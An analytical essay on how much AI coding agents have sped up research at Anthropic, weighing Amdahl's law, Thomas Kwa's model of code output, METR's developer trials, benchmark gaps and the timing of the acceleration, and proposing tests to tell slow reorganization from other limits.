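If AI makes 55 out of 100 hours of research work go 12 times faster, those 55 hours shrink to 4.6 and the other 45 stay the same. The total is then 49.6 hours, so the work goes about twice as fast, even with no lag in adjustment. If AI did its part instantly, the work would still take 45 hours, a speed-up of only 2.2 times.

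This is an illustration, not an estimate, because 55 percent is just the share that turns 12 into 2. A share of 30 percent would give 1.4, and 80 percent would give 3.75. The example also assumes that Anthropic's staff had in mind only the tasks they use AI for, though they were describing their work in general.

Amdahl's law doesn't explain why the other 45 hours stay the same, and the figures of 12 and 2 fit more than one explanation. If all 45 are computing time, Anthropic already gets the full speedup its tools allow. But suppose 20 are computing time and 25 are review and meetings, which a reorganization could cut to 5. Research would then go 3.4 times as fast, and a lab going only twice as fast would have less than half of the possible gain.

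### What eight times as much code can do for research

Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If each result still took as much code as before, and coding had taken up half of researchers' time, their code output could at most double. At Anthropic it rose eightfold, so either the extra code allows research that people couldn't do before, or much of it adds little.

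Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a model in July 2026 of how far the extra code could raise research output. In its simplest form:

research output = code^α × other work^(1 − α)

Here α is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, research output is then multiplied by 8^0.5, or 2.8. If coding had taken only 30 percent of researchers' time, output would be multiplied by 1.9.

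The result depends much less on how well code can replace other kinds of research work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers who code faster will move their time elsewhere, so they need an enormous speed-up in coding to produce eight times as much. If it is a perfect replacement, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. Three cases of Kwa's model, all with eight times the code:

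| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (the formula above) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Perfectly | 4 times | Nearly 100% | 4 times |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because a line of code may now be worth less. In METR's first trial with programmers, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83, the midpoint Kwa uses, leaves a 4.4-fold rise, for which the formula gives 2.1. A line may also be worth less because people now write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

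Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush finds a twofold gain for a single researcher plausible, but thinks Kwa relied too heavily on one measure. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it is nearly worthless, useful code has risen only about 2.5-fold. The formula then gives 1.6.

The model can't detect an adjustment lag because Kwa assumes that researchers already divide their time between coding and other work in the way that helps research most. At a lab that is still reorganizing, people may write more code simply because an agent is available and a reviewer isn't.

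Kwa's figures also describe the gain from faster researchers before accounting for any shortage of computing power. Under a rough formula he cites from Ryan Greenblatt, the whole research program speeds up by this gain raised to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same, so a gain of 2.8 becomes a speed-up of 1.8. That is close to the 1.7 that METR's estimates imply for AI's contribution at Anthropic, but both numbers are uncertain enough that the match could easily be luck.

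### METR's trials with programmers

Trials can test what people only report in surveys. In its first trial, METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task in their own projects. With the tools of early 2025, the developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between what developers believed and what happened still matters for interpreting self-reports.

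If the developers thought a task took 0.8 times as long with AI when it took 1.19 times as long, they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, their estimate of 12 should have been 8. Greenblatt's formula turns 8 into 3.1, close to the top of the range METR considers plausible for Anthropic. So a moderate overestimate and limited computing power could together explain most of the gap without any adjustment lag. But there is no particular reason to think Anthropic's staff misjudge their speed by the same factor.

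METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten returning developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

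Both later results are consistent with no effect, and METR calls them unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it.

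A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the gain. Say AI saves a developer 5 percent of the time on nine tasks that take four hours each by hand, and cuts a tenth task from 20 hours to two. AI reduces the total time for all ten by 35 percent, but if the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5 percent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It also doubts the recorded times of people who ran several agents, since they often worked on something else while an agent was busy.

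*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates how much this matters. It finds speed-ups of 5 to 25 percent depending on the context, compared with about 6 percent overall. Under assumptions chosen to favor large gains, the overall figure rises to 20 percent. That is still far below a twelvefold gain, but these figures are for open-source developers using 2025 tools, not Anthropic's staff using an unreleased model from late 2026.

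The returning developers' results may have improved because they had learned to use AI or because the tools were better, and the trials can't separate the two. The new developers gained less, but this is weak evidence that practice helps, because their projects were more varied, with more small and recent ones, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

The trials also can't measure reorganization. Nobody will redesign a project's review process around agents if developers are randomly assigned to work with or without them on each task. METR is considering other designs, including one in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none. To measure reorganization, METR would have to assign AI to whole teams.

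### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest, partly because benchmark designers choose tasks that a computer can grade. The length of task that OpenAI's AI could finish 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. If Naam is right, the labs are getting less from their agents than benchmark scores imply because the agents can't yet do more.

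But results in real work also depend on the company. An agent can fail because it has no access to a database, or because nobody has written down how the team wants the job done. The company could fix both problems without a better model, so some of what Naam attributes to the tools may be unfinished adjustment. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI, so his argument is only indirect evidence about the gap at Anthropic.

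### Dating the lag at Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and METR measures the acceleration from October 2025. Eight months would be a short lag compared with most of the DevOps conversions, but the lag's start and end dates are both uncertain. Anthropic's staff may have had coding agents before the public release, which would make the lag longer.

METR doesn't explain in its summary whether it chose October 2025 as the dividing line or estimated it from the scores. If METR chose the date, it doesn't show when the acceleration began. If progress had stayed at its old pace until March 2026 and then nearly tripled, the average since October would still be about twice the old pace. Epoch AI shows how to estimate such a date in its work on whether AI capabilities have accelerated. One of its methods fits a line that may bend once and uses a statistical rule to decide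 whether the bend improves the fit enough to include.

Other start dates for the acceleration seem to fit Anthropic's scores too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the scores quite well. Starting the faster progress ten weeks after an early version of Mythos gave a rate of 1.69 times. On this reading, much of the acceleration began in 2026, about a year or more after Claude Code came out.

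The scores also lag behind the research because a lab has to train a model before anyone can test it. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining, the long first stage of training, take three to six months to show up. If AI tools caused a rise in scores in October 2025, the research behind it may have sped up between April and July, only two to five months after Claude Code's release.

The tools may not have caused that rise at all. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and the thread suggests that the same change in training, arriving later, may explain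 it. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so it would have needed months to get the full benefit of the method. This is possible, and it fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher favors an explanation other than AI, and Anthropic removed that explanation from the published report. But METR, which saw far more of the internal data than any outside commenter, credits AI with most of the later acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right about 2025, the eight months are not evidence of how quickly Anthropic adjusted to coding agents.

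Even exact dates would not distinguish slow adjustment from weak early agents, because the models kept improving. Research would speed up in late 2025 if Anthropic adjusted almost at once but the agent of February 2025 could do little for research and a useful one arrived only months later. It would also speed up then if the first agent was already good enough and Anthropic needed eight months to learn how to use it.

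METR's first trial supports the idea that the early tools were too weak, since they slowed experienced developers down. Honeycomb's experience does too, because its engineers mostly held back until better models arrived. But a team that had spent 2025 improving its tests would also have been better prepared for those models. Teams could therefore take more than a year to adjust to coding agents in general, but only weeks to adjust to each new model.

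### Three tests

Researchers could tell slow adjustment apart from other limits by tracking the pace of research, such as useful experiments finished per month, both after a better model arrives and while the model stays the same.

| Explanation | When a better model arrives | While the model stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfinished reorganization | Output rises slowly over the following months | Output keeps rising |
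| Tools not good enough | Output jumps | Output soon levels off |
| Fixed limits | Output barely changes | Output stays level unless the lab adds computing power |
| Inflated self-reports | Staff report a jump that output doesn't show | Reported gains stay far above measured ones |

One test is whether output jumps when a model is released or rises slowly afterward. The new model's own score can't be used for this test, because it reflects research done before anyone could use the model. Claude Mythos scored very well, but any effect it had as a research tool would appear only in later models' scores.

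The index is also too imprecise to give a quick answer. Anthropic's models gain about 29 points a year on the faster trend in METR's graph, which implies about 15 a year on the earlier trend, a difference of little more than 1 point a month. Two models that dprkay takes to be versions of the same one differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. Detecting a change of pace could therefore take many months, and by then researchers would probably have a newer model.

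Effects on code output can be seen sooner. At the company that set out to double its output, developers' gains grew for nine months after they started using AI, as one would expect if they were still adjusting. But the models also improved during those months, so some of the growth may have come from better tools.

Another test is to compare firms that get the same model on the same day, so that differences in the model can't explain why some benefit sooner. The comparison should use the time each firm takes to level off, not the size of its gain. If AI can speed up only 30 percent of the payroll company's work, the company can't go more than about 1.4 times as fast, however well it reorganizes. Suppose it levels off at 1.35 times its old speed after three months, while a lab levels off at twice its old speed after nine. The payroll company adjusted faster, even though the lab gained more.

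However, the same model can be more useful at one firm than at another because firms run it with different amounts of compute. Thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's claim that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. The number is rough, but a lab that can run a hundred attempts at a problem has a better tool than a customer that can run only one. Comparing software companies with similar budgets would be fairer, but it would show only how those companies differ from one another, not whether labs are faster.

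The most direct test would be for a lab to keep some randomly chosen teams on one model for six months while the others upgrade. If the first group's output kept rising, people would still be learning or reorganizing. If it leveled off after a month while the upgraded teams pulled ahead, the model would have been the limit. The lab could also give some of the teams on the old model more computing power, to see whether a shortage of it was holding them back.

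A lab in a close race would be reluctant to keep researchers on an old model for so long, and METR's trouble recruiting developers suggests that the researchers would object too. Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced on 30 November, is a rough substitute. If customers using the same Claude model keep getting more done during the weeks of the pause, they are probably still adjusting. The software around the model would also have to stay the same, because an earlier improvement to it raised use at Honeycomb.
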